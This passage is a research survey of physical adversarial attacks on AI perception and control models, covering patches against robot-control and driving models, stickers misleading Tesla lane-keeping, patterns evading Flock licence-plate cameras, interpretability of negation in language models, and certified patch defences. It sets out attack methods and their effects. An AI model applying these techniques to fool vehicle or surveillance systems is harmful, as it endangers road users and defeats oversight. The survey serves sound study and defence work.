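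The failure began in the part of the system that names objects. HomeRobot normally uses a detector that written words don't affect, so the sticker would not have worked on the unmodified robot. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP, which confuses written names with objects, to imitate other robots that use such models. The system marked an object as the target whenever its CLIP similarity score reached 0.28. Real targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects at most 0.25, but a sticker with the target's name could also reach 0.28.

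The robot then saved the wrong label in its map of the home and didn't check it again before grasping. Sometimes it explored for several more seconds before coming back for the sticker. In the 19 trials where the attack failed, the sticker's score never reached 0.28. The researchers attribute the low scores to viewing angle and obstruction.

The 67.8% applies only to the 59 trials, about 5% of the total, in which the robot could already find its target, pick it up and carry it to the right place. The simulator also lets a robot pick up anything close enough, without modelling contact between the gripper and the object. A real gripper might have failed to lift a sticker. The experiment is better evidence of how an error spreads through such a system than of how often a real robot would fetch the wrong object.

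### Models that turn pictures into movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements directly. Since it doesn't output object labels, researchers measure whether the robot completes its task.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch 18 centimetres square cut the success rate of a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B, an open model, from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The arm handled the wrong objects or failed to finish, though nothing in the description suggests that the patch hid the objects. The researchers mounted the patch on a stand facing the camera, which avoids most problems with viewing angle.

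*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compares an optimised patch with an ordinary one, used as a control, on a standard set of simulated tasks. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with the ordinary patch, so an unfamiliar object in view was enough to cause some failures. With the optimised patch, which was computed without access to the model, it failed 79.3% of the time in the more realistic of two patch settings. The optimised pattern therefore accounts for about 40 percentage points of that failure rate.

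The same researchers tested a real arm that was supposed to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they brought the printed patch into view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they brought it back. This pattern makes a chance fault unlikely, although the test covered only one arm and one task. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a method meant to make patches less specific. It attaches the patch to an object involved in the task and optimises a single pattern across many tasks, with tests on five robot-control models.

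These results are more relevant to foundation models than the stop-sign trials, because OpenVLA adapts a large pretrained model while YOLO is a specialised detector. A wrong output from OpenVLA also leads more directly to a wrong action, since there is no separate tracking software between the model and the motors.

Text in a scene can also influence a robot's model by acting as an instruction or prompt, as Han, Wu and Chen (2026) describe in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*.

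### Driving models

Researchers have begun similar tests on models that plan a car's route from camera pictures. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) uses a simulator to test whether patches can make vision-language driving models overlook pedestrians at a crossing or steer wrongly on a motorway. The simulated car carries out each decision and then receives new pictures, so the test can measure how the car drives as well as what the model recognises.

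*Off the Rails* (2026) compares patches with digital attacks on several route planners. Patches lowered the score of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%, but digital attacks badly disrupted it. The paper attributes the patches' small effect to the difficulty of making one patch work in many scenes, and warns against treating this result as evidence of general robustness.

An attacker may not need an optimised patch to cause a dangerous action. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by matching points between two views. Simple repeating patterns caused false matches, and on one commercial camera they made obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real-world driving test, half a second of these false distances was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving program.

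### Tests on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. A larger test, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), gave much less consistent results. Wang, Xie and colleagues drove four recent production car models past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park. They used three published attacks, computed each on two public detectors, and tested every sign that each car could recognise. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

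Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in every run and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6%, but their rates didn't predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, and one of the two successes came from the attack with the lowest, 18.9%.

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, so a driver relying on the dashboard display would have had no warning. The test checked what this display showed, not whether a car failed to brake. The cars drove at only 5 mph, so they had more chances to detect each sign than at normal speed.

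Wang and colleagues suggest that memory protects many commercial systems. Three of the four cars could detect a sign for one second and still remember it a minute later, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To make the car see a false sign, it needs to succeed only once. If there are n independent moments and the attack works at each with probability p, the chances are:

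- **Hiding a real sign:** pⁿ
- **Creating a false sign:** 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of ten moments, it has about a 0.1% chance of hiding a sign at all ten and about a 99.9% chance of creating a false sign at least once. Some attacks with success rates of 50% to 90% by the usual measure fell to 6.6% or less when the researchers accounted for the system's memory, even though the attacker had full access to the detector.

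But memory can't explain the results for stop signs in their own road test. Of the two cars that recognised stop signs, the one without this memory was the one on which every attack failed, while attacks succeeded twice on the other. Differences between the cars' detectors, which are trade secrets, probably mattered more.

#### Stickers on the road

In the best-known test on a production car, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent put three small stickers on a road in 2019. A Tesla Model S in its assisted-steering mode moved into the lane for oncoming traffic, as CyberScoop reported in *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*. The team had separately found a way to break into the car's computer, and some coverage conflated the two findings. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, the lane test did not require a hacked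 car.

Tesla called the sticker attack unrealistic, MIT Technology Review reported. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, a further study on a Model S, Jing, Tang and colleagues also used unobtrusive markings to create a false lane and misdirect the steering. A driver would be unlikely to mistake a few stickers for a lane, so this is a sensitivity failure. However, the Tencent team tested software from 2018, so its result is weak evidence about the cars Tesla sells now.

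### Demonstrations and attacks

The most prominent recent tests on a product in use were of Flock cameras, which read licence plates and record other details of passing cars for American police. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, used 31 million computer tests to develop patterns meant to stop the cameras' software from recognising a car. In August 2026 he wrapped a Toyota Yaris in one of these patterns and drove it past a live Flock camera at DEF CON, a security conference. According to Bitdefender, the camera filmed the car but its software logged nothing.

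In September, Carscoops (2026) described a test with a different result. The camera identified an unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. The pattern was meant to bring this below 75%, the level at which the camera reportedly stops saving photographs. The camera still detected the car with the pattern on, and at times the pattern seemed to make no difference. A pattern that works only in some light or from some angles could produce both results. In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) also noted significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

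Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, designed a printed frame that goes around a number plate and is intended to be legal. They attacked an open-source plate reader whose parameters they could inspect, which is easier than attacking Flock's private software.

All of these tests on cars and cameras are demonstrations by researchers, journalists or the pattern's designer. People who want to disable Flock cameras have used a simpler method, vandalism, as OPB reported in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). A brief, general search of news from 2025 and 2026 found no confirmed malicious use of an adversarial patch or negated text, though a more targeted search might find one.

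Guesmi and colleagues write that adversarial attacks have "manifested in real-world scenarios", but their evidence is another experiment, which showed that printed images can fool classifiers.

The lack of confirmed attacks is some evidence that criminals prefer other methods. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out, and neither takes any knowledge of machine learning. But the lack of confirmed attacks doesn't show whether the models would withstand one.

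Successful attacks would also be hard to notice. If a pattern keeps a car out of a camera's records, the operator has no record to investigate. If a car's detector misses a stop sign with stickers on it, the failure may look like an ordinary error, since detectors also miss plain signs. Malicious negation would be even harder to identify, because a sentence containing "not" looks normal. Someone who noticed the model's error would still have to show that the writer had inserted the word to cause it.

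## Studies of model internals: how negation and patches take effect

A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" may have failed to encode the "not", or it may have encoded it and still output "Madrid". The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell which happened.

The models in these studies are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or word fragments in text, small squares in images) and keeps a vector for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. A language model uses the final vector at the last position to score every possible next word.

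The strongest evidence comes from causal interventions. Researchers change one component, such as the output of an attention head, run the rest of the model as usual, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the component mattered for that input. But a head may serve several functions, and the later layers were not trained on the altered values, so part of the change may be a side effect of the intervention. Altering randomly chosen components in the same way helps estimate the size of this side effect.

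### Models that register "not" and still answer wrongly

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 648 pairs of unfinished sentences to six open base models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters. Base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should continue with "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should continue with "dog". A model was correct if it scored the right word above the wrong one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

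They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the scores moved in the right direction when "not" replaced "indeed". Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points after "indeed" and by 1 point after "not". The model still gets the negated sentence wrong, but the pair counts toward sensitivity. The last column gives accuracy on negated sentences after the researchers disabled attention in the later layers.

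| Model | Correct with "indeed" | Correct with "not" | Sensitivity | Correct with "not", late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

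Models are probably not guessing on negated sentences, even though their scores look like it. Zhou and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of pretraining. Accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. A model that was guessing would have stayed near 50%, so the early copies must have systematically preferred the familiar answer.

Sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts any shift, however small. It may also overstate the effect of "not", since some of the shift may come from "indeed" strengthening the expected answer. A check with randomly chosen answer words ruled out chance, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two words.

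The researchers disabled a head by letting a token attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no information about the sentence. This is less drastic than deleting the head's output, because the last token already placed 64% to 80% of its attention on these two positions. Disabling all attention from layer 17 of 32 onwards gave the best result in Llama 3.1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that heads in the later layers promote words that usually go with the topic, such as "frog" with "amphibian", and so override a better answer earlier layers had begun to form.

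The gain in the last column is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many starting layers and reported the best one, using the same sentences for both. Even so, about a third of the negated answers were wrong, so the late heads can't explain all the errors. Accuracy on the "indeed" sentences was nearly back to normal by the chosen layer, but these sentences are short and need only one more word, so late attention may matter much more in longer texts.

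### Building "solid" or suppressing "gas"

A model asked to name a material that is not a gas at room temperature could use what Zhou and colleagues call suppression or construction. In suppression, it would activate materials in general and then lower the scores of the gases. In construction, it would first build a representation of "not a gas", which would favour "solid" and then particular solids.

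They traced the process in Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B and found signs of both. Attention first copies the "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a simple classifier given the vector at that position could detect almost perfectly whether the phrase was negated. In Llama, heads around layer 14 then pass the combined information to the last position, and disabling these heads sharply reduced accuracy. In the gas example, the output of these heads raised the score of "solid", and a later MLP raised "metal" and "silver".

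To see how common each process was, the researchers converted the attention outputs into the ten words they raised most and the ten they lowered most, then used another language model to find the relevant ones. In more than 80% of the examples, at least one layer raised a word related to the negated idea, such as "inland" for "not located near the ocean". In more than 30%, at least one layer lowered a word related to the original idea, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe".

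Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction is the main process, but their count is biased toward that conclusion because far more words are incompatible with "in Asia" than belong to it. Matches were also easy to find. The search covered nine layers, which gave each example 90 chances of a match, and some matches were tenuous, such as "remaining" for "not biodegradable". The location of the matches supports the conclusion better, because they peaked at layer 14, where disabling attention did the most damage.

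### A shared direction for negation

Yoon and colleagues, whose benchmark showed how often models repeat an answer under negation, also studied what happens inside four open models when the answer does change. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B. For each question, they took the vector h at the last position with and without the negation and calculated the difference. The average of these differences is the negation direction, d:

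d = average of [h(with "not") − h(without "not")]

The individual differences were very similar even when the answers were unrelated. In layer 22, their average cosine similarity to d was 0.85. The researchers then subtracted d from the vector for a negated question, h′ = h − βd, where β sets the strength. This restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. At β = 1 in layer 24, the rate was 41.8%, compared with 4.6% when they reran the model without the subtraction.

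The effect was much weaker outside the Gemma family. With β = 1 at one chosen layer per model, the rate of original answers rose from 14% to 40% in Gemma 3 4B and from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B, but it stayed at about 20% in Llama 3.1 8B. Other layers might have worked better, but on this evidence a single direction doesn't control negation in every model.

Hardly any of the signal travels straight from "not" to the last position. In Gemma 3 12B, it goes first to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and reaches the last position several layers later. Yoon and colleagues found three changes there:

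- Some heads that normally attend to "Spain", and so help to retrieve "Madrid", attend to it less. In one such head, attention to words of this kind fell from 36% to 9%.
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Certain MLP neurons favour a stock alternative, such as "Paris", largely regardless of which city the question rules out.

Researchers tested these components by resetting five attention heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without "not". The original answer returned in 56% of cases. The gap between the two answers' scores moved 35% of the way back to its original value, compared with 2% when randomly chosen components were reset. The selected components clearly matter, but most of the shift must come from elsewhere.

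In one test, the neurons worked mainly by suppressing answers, which doesn't fit the description of them as promoters of an alternative. When the researchers doubled the changes that "not" had caused in the neurons, the original answer became far less likely and the alternative slightly less likely, so the alternative gained only relative to the original.

### Why confident answers are harder to overturn

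When Gemma 3 12B wrongly repeated its answer, the same changes occurred but were smaller. Attention from the head mentioned above fell from 38% to 17%, instead of from 36% to 9%. Strengthening the changes corrected many failures. Doubling the neurons' response to "not" cut the share of repeated answers from 100% to 59%. Removing what five of the retrieval heads took from words like "Spain" cut it only to 95%.

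This would explain why models more often repeat answers they are confident in. If "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 3 points and "not" shifts the gap by 5 in favor of "Paris", the answer changes. If "Madrid" leads by 8, it is still 3 points ahead after the same shift. Switching to the stock alternative doesn't help when that alternative is the answer the question excludes.

This account leaves the source of the extra confidence unknown. If failures occur because the model retrieves the original answer more strongly, the retrieval heads should support that answer more in failures than in successes. Yoon and colleagues found no such increase in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was weaker in failures.

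They tested the diagnosis by retraining Gemma 3 12B with a method called ALiT. It takes the shift in scores that "not" already causes and enlarges it:

target scores = scores without "not" + β × (scores with "not" − scores without "not")

The program picks the smallest β, starting from 1, at which some other answer beats the original by as much as the original had led its closest rival. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 4 without "not", and they score 7 and 6 with it. The negation has narrowed the gap by 5 points, but putting "Paris" 6 points ahead takes a shift of 12, so β is 12/5 = 2.4. Multiplying each score's change by 2.4 gives targets of 2.8 for "Madrid" and 8.8 for "Paris". The correction is larger when the model was more confident in its original answer. A second term in the training penalises any change in how the model answers ordinary questions.

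All the training questions came from PopQA, one of the benchmark's six datasets. The table compares ALiT with three standard methods. Variety is 100% minus the share of the most common answer among questions of the same type, so a low figure means the model keeps giving the same replacement.

| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other five datasets | New answer of the right kind, other five | Variety, other five |
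|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised training on a replacement answer | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Penalty on the original answer | 99.9% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

ALiT also left general ability almost unchanged, with an average of 77.7% on four standard tests, compared with 78.0% before. Its targets contain only an amplified version of the model's own response to "not". Amplification was enough, which supports the view that the original response was in the right direction but too weak.

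It is less clear that the correction needs to depend on confidence. The other methods ignore confidence and changed at least as many answers, although each had a worse side effect. The comparison doesn't include a version of ALiT with the same margin for every question, which would have settled the point. Yoon and colleagues also report that ALiT changed 67% of answers when the stock alternative differed from the original answer and 40% when it was the same. These figures are puzzling because both are well below the overall rates of 85% and 97%, which is possible only if the groups were averaged differently.

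### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that the effect of "not" reaches the last position through other words and arrives in the middle layers. In both, when a model answered wrongly, it had usually still responded to the negation internally. Most of the repeated answers in the paired tests may therefore have occurred because the model responded too weakly to "not".

The two groups disagree about what goes wrong afterwards. Zhou and colleagues blame a competing process, in which late heads promote the familiar word, while Yoon and colleagues think the negation process itself pushes too weakly or towards the wrong alternative. Yoon and colleagues found that removing the contribution of five retrieval heads corrected only 5% of failures, which is evidence against a simple version of the competing-process explanation. But Zhou and colleagues disabled all the attention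 in the later layers, a much broader change, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The prompts may account for some of the disagreement about construction and suppression. "Not a gas" has an obvious counterpart, "solid", which a model can learn to construct, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves a long list of other cities, from which a model can easily choose by falling back on a default answer. The models also differed, and even with Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams used, one study tested the base model and the other an instruction-tuned version.

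Neither study looked at sentiment, where "good" and "bad" are obvious opposites. If the guess about counterparts is right, models should handle "The film was not good" more easily than most of these cases. Both teams traced the internals only of models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest commercial systems may work differently.

### How people process negation

Yoon and colleagues contrast their models with human readers. They summarise a view, going back to a 1972 study by Herbert Clark and William Chase, that people first represent a statement without the "not" and then revise it. According to later work, the two steps overlap, and context and the available alternatives affect the meaning as it forms. On either account, readers use the meaning without the "not" to work out what to exclude, whereas the models seemed to retrieve less of that meaning.

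Zhou and colleagues draw a different comparison, citing neuroscience research for the view that people build a representation of the negated idea, which would make their models rather like people. One of the cited studies, by Arianna Zuanazzi and colleagues (2024), supports this view only partly. Its title reports that negation "mitigates rather than inverts" the brain's representation of adjectives. If "not good" leaves a reader with a weakened "good" rather than a full "bad", that sounds at least as much like suppression.

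Ready opposites may matter for people too. Ruth Mayo and colleagues (2004) compared "I am not guilty" with "I am innocent" and proposed that successful negation may depend on the schema a person uses to encode it. "Not guilty" has a ready opposite in "innocent", much as "not a gas" has one in "solid". But the human experiments used different sentences and measures from the model studies, so they can suggest how people and models differ but not by how much.

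### How a patch draws attention

Brown and colleagues explained their toaster patch by saying that the network found it more salient than any real object. Vision transformers give this idea a more exact form, because their attention weights can be read off. Each square of the picture has a query vector q and a key vector k. The weight that a square with query q gives to square j is:

weight of j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ / √d), summed over all squares i

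Here d is the length of the vectors. In an image divided into 196 squares with equal scores, each square gets about 0.5% of the attention. If an attacker raises one square's score by 8, the exponential multiplies that square's weight by nearly 3,000, and after rescaling it gets 94% of the attention.

An attacker needs one key to be the best match for most of the queries at once. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is possible because the queries in a trained network tend to lie close together and far from the keys. A patch that moves one key towards the cluster of queries can make that key the best match for nearly all of them.

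Ordinary gradient attacks make little use of this weakness. When one square has nearly all the attention, small changes to the scores hardly affect the weights, so the gradient does little to guide the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack's objective that directly rewards a higher score for the patch. They put a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, covering 0.5% of a standard photograph and 0.17% of a large one. The table gives the share of photographs that each network still classified correctly.

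| Network | No patch | Ordinary attack | Attack aimed at attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, large pictures | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, large pictures | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet50 (no attention) | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |

Designing patches to capture attention made a large difference for ViT-B on large images but almost none for DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but was trained differently. Patches can therefore work in other ways, even in a transformer.

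The most direct evidence comes from DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues optimized a patch only to draw attention in the first transformer layer, without regard to the detector's output. In one version of DETR, the patch reduced average precision from 54.4 to 2.1, while an ordinary attack with a patch of the same size reduced it only to 31.8. The patch covered less than 1% of the picture, and the researchers excluded detections that mostly overlapped it, so it can't have worked by covering the objects. With smaller patches and another version of DETR, however, drawing attention did no better than the ordinary attack.

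In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) asked whether any damaged square would have this effect. They compared DeiT-small with a ResNet50 that they had trained in exactly the same way. Damaging 96 of the 196 squares with noise, blur and similar faults fooled the transformer on 7.4% of photographs and the ResNet on 18.2%. An adversarial pattern computed for a single square fooled the transformer on 61.5% and the ResNet on 30.6%. Attention maps showed that the transformer largely ignored the damaged squares but attended to the adversarial ones. Attention seems both to protect the transformer from accidental damage and to expose it to attack.

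The capture was usually partial. Gu and colleagues found that the pixel with the greatest influence on DeiT-small's score for the correct class lay inside the adversarial square in only 8.3% of cases, though that is far more than the square's 0.5% share of the picture. An attention map also can't show that the shift in attention caused the wrong answer. Their better evidence for this is that patches did less harm after they smoothed the attention weights so that no single square could dominate.

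In both studies, the attacker had access to the model's parameters and fitted the pattern to one photograph. Gu and colleagues note that universal patches, which an attacker could print and reuse, rarely fool a network when they cover only one square. So these results show how sensitive attention is in the worst case, and a printed patch would have to be larger to fool a network reliably.

More recent work starts from this effect. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes patches as "hijacking attention" in vision transformers. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports the same effect in OpenVLA, the robot-control model from the physical trials. When an optimised patch was placed in the corner of the camera image, attention from the instruction's words went mainly to the patch, and much less to the robot arm and the objects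 it was meant to handle. A patch of random noise in the same corner left attention largely unchanged. This fits the earlier finding that an ordinary patch made OpenVLA fail far less often than an optimised one.

### The heads that carry written words in CLIP

A written label can affect CLIP without such a trick, because some of CLIP's attention heads normally process text in images. Goh and colleagues had found neurons that respond both to an object and to its name. *Dyslexify* (2025), by Lorenz Hufe and colleagues, traced how CLIP processes written words. CLIP gathers its overall description of a picture in one extra vector, the class token. The researchers trained simple classifiers on this vector after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about an added word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

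They then measured each head's attention to the part of the image containing text. Starting with the highest-scoring heads, they blocked heads one at a time from writing to the class token, and kept the change if it improved accuracy on photographs with a misleading word. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point. They left at most a tenth of the heads switched off.

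A further test gives stronger evidence that these heads cause the errors. It raised or lowered the heads' attention to the picture instead of switching the heads off. CLIP chose the written word more often as this attention increased and the object more often as it decreased.

The table shows how switching off the heads affected five CLIP models. Blurring the added word in the picture itself shows roughly how much accuracy could be recovered. The last column is a separate test in which CLIP has to recognise printed words from a short list.

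| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy with a misleading word | Same, heads off | Same, word blurred | Word reading, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
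| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

In ViT-B, eight heads account for about nine tenths of the accuracy that blurring recovers. In ViT-G, 29 heads account for only two thirds, so some of the word's influence must pass through other parts of the model. As the last column shows, an intervention that hardly affects object recognition can halve a model's ability to read, which tests on objects alone would miss. Disabling late attention in language models may also have side effects that went undetected, since Zhou and colleagues tested it only on short sentences.

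In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object that *Dyslexify* measures where a head attends but doesn't check what information it passes on. They broke each head's output into separate features and collected the pictures that activated each feature most. The pictures for an object feature look alike, such as a set of Siamese cats, while those for a text feature may have only similar writing in common. Heads dominated by text features are probably the ones that process writing in images, and this method finds them without labelled photographs.

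On a set of only 180 photographs with misleading notes, redirecting those heads away from the picture raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 82.4%, compared with 63.7% for *Dyslexify*. On a set of 1,000, the advantage was much smaller, at 69.9% compared with 66.1%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one percentage point, or by 0.2 points when the researchers intervened only on heads whose output was unusually strong.

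The two teams can't have found quite the same heads. In *Dyslexify*, the ViT-B head that attended most to writing was in layer 6 of 12, whereas Liu and colleagues searched only the last fifth of the layers. Information about the written word probably passes through several heads in sequence, and interrupting it at either point helps.

Both interventions act on the class token. LLaVA and similar systems also use the vectors of the individual squares, so a written word could still reach the language model even after these heads stop passing it to the class token.

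## Tests of defences

The heads that carry written words can be switched off after a model has been trained. Adversarial training is an older and more general defence that changes how the model is trained.

### Adversarial training of image encoders

Adversarial training is a problem with two levels:

min over θ of E [ max over permitted x′ of J(θ, x′, y) ]

J is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, θ is the model's parameters, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner level holds θ fixed and searches for the permitted edit x′ that raises the loss most, usually with projected gradient descent. The outer level adjusts θ to lower the loss on the edited inputs. Training alternates between the two, editing each new batch of pictures before updating θ on it. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

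According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), undefended CLIP's average accuracy on 14 datasets falls from 62.03% to 0.05% under an attack that changes each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. Repeating CLIP's pretraining with adversarial examples would take a great deal of computation, so researchers fine-tune the pretrained encoder on them instead. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) identifies TeCoA, published by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues in 2023, as the first method to do this. TeCoA attacks an image by moving its vector away from the vector of the caption that names its class, then trains the encoder to move it back. Mao and colleagues reported that accuracy under attack rose by an average of more than 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

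Fine-tuning of this kind usually lowers accuracy on unedited pictures, and much of the later work tries to limit that loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* attacks captioned web pictures similar to CLIP's original training data and penalises the encoder when an attacked picture's vector moves too far. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on unedited pictures that is on average 2.5% higher than with FARE, an earlier method, but still lower than with unmodified CLIP.

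The protection also depends on which edits were permitted in training. An encoder trained against changes of one brightness step has not been trained against patches, which can change a pixel by all 255. The digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues trained had almost no protection against changes 50% larger than those used in training, and the ImageNet-Patch patches reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks about as much as that of ordinary networks. For text models, *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) also cites two studies in which adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training but less well against others. A developer can train on patches instead, but the search for the worst patch during training may miss it, so good test results still don't guarantee protection.

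### PatchCleanser: two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) offered such a guarantee for any image classifier. If a black mask covers the whole patch, the patch can't affect the answer. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the program tries masks all over the picture and then has to select one of the resulting answers.

In a picture divided into 6 × 6 cells, a patch might fill a 2 × 2 block. Nine masks of 3 × 3 cells start at column 1, 3 or 4 and at row 1, 3 or 4. Wherever the patch goes, at least one mask covers all of it. For example, a patch on columns 2 and 3 fits under a mask that starts at column 1, and a patch on columns 3 and 4 fits under one that starts at column 3.

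Suppose the picture shows a dog and the attacker puts a patch in the top left corner to make the classifier answer "cat". Only mask A, in that corner, covers the whole patch.

1. The program applies each mask separately and classifies the nine results. With mask A, the answer is "dog". Suppose that another mask, B, gives "fox" and the other seven give "cat".
2. If all nine answers agreed, the program would return that answer and stop. Here they disagree, so it checks the minority answers, "dog" and "fox".
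3. It leaves mask B in place and adds each of the nine masks in turn as a second mask. Adding A removes the patch, so the answer becomes "dog". Adding B again changes nothing, so the answer is still "fox". The answers disagree, and the program rejects "fox".
4. It does the same with mask A. The patch is already gone, so every second mask gives "dog". The program accepts this answer and returns "dog".

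If no minority answer passed the check, the program would return the majority answer.

The certificate requires the classifier to answer "dog" on the picture without a patch under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Nine masks make 45 such pairs. If the classifier meets this condition, the attacker can't get a wrong answer at any stage. The first-round answers can't all be "cat", because mask A gives "dog". No wrong minority answer can pass the second round, because adding A always produces a "dog". If "dog" is in the minority, it passes the check with mask A, so the program never falls back on a wrong majority. The argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so it also covers future patch designs.

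Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks, so certifying one image took up to 666 runs of the classifier. With a vision transformer, they certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence. Accuracy on images without a patch was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below that of the undefended model.

The guarantee holds only for the patch sizes and shapes the defender planned for. In a sample of 500 photographs, 63.2% were certified against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but 45.8% were certified against two patches of 1% each. For a single 1% patch, the share fell from 68.2% when the patch had to be square to 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle.

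Certification also requires the correct label and a photograph known to have no patch. It therefore shows how a model performs on a test set, but users can't rely on it to decide whether to trust the model's answer on a new photograph. *MRCert* (2026) attempts to certify answers on photographs that may already contain a patch.

### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figure for the same ImageNet test, certifying 75.5% of photographs. Its program uses one round of masks, placed so that a fixed number k of them, usually six, cover any possible patch. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the program returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

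The published proofs cover only the placement of the masks, not the voting rule, which can return the wrong label. Suppose there are 40 masks, and the six that cover the patch give the correct label, "dog". If the patch produces "cat" under 33 of the others and leaves one at "dog", then "dog" appears seven times. No label appears exactly six times, so the rule returns the majority answer, "cat". A real patch might not produce this pattern, but a certificate has to rule it out.

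The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, an older masking defence that detects an attack but doesn't recover the right answer. A safer figure for recovering the answer is the 64.9% that Lyu and colleagues quote for MSGreedyCutout, an earlier method. By that figure, progress on ImageNet since 2021 has been small.

A weaker guarantee can cover larger patches. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies only that the correct label stays among a model's top few answers. At a patch size of 96 pixels, this guarantee held for 29.9% to 57.3% of test samples.

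#### Road signs

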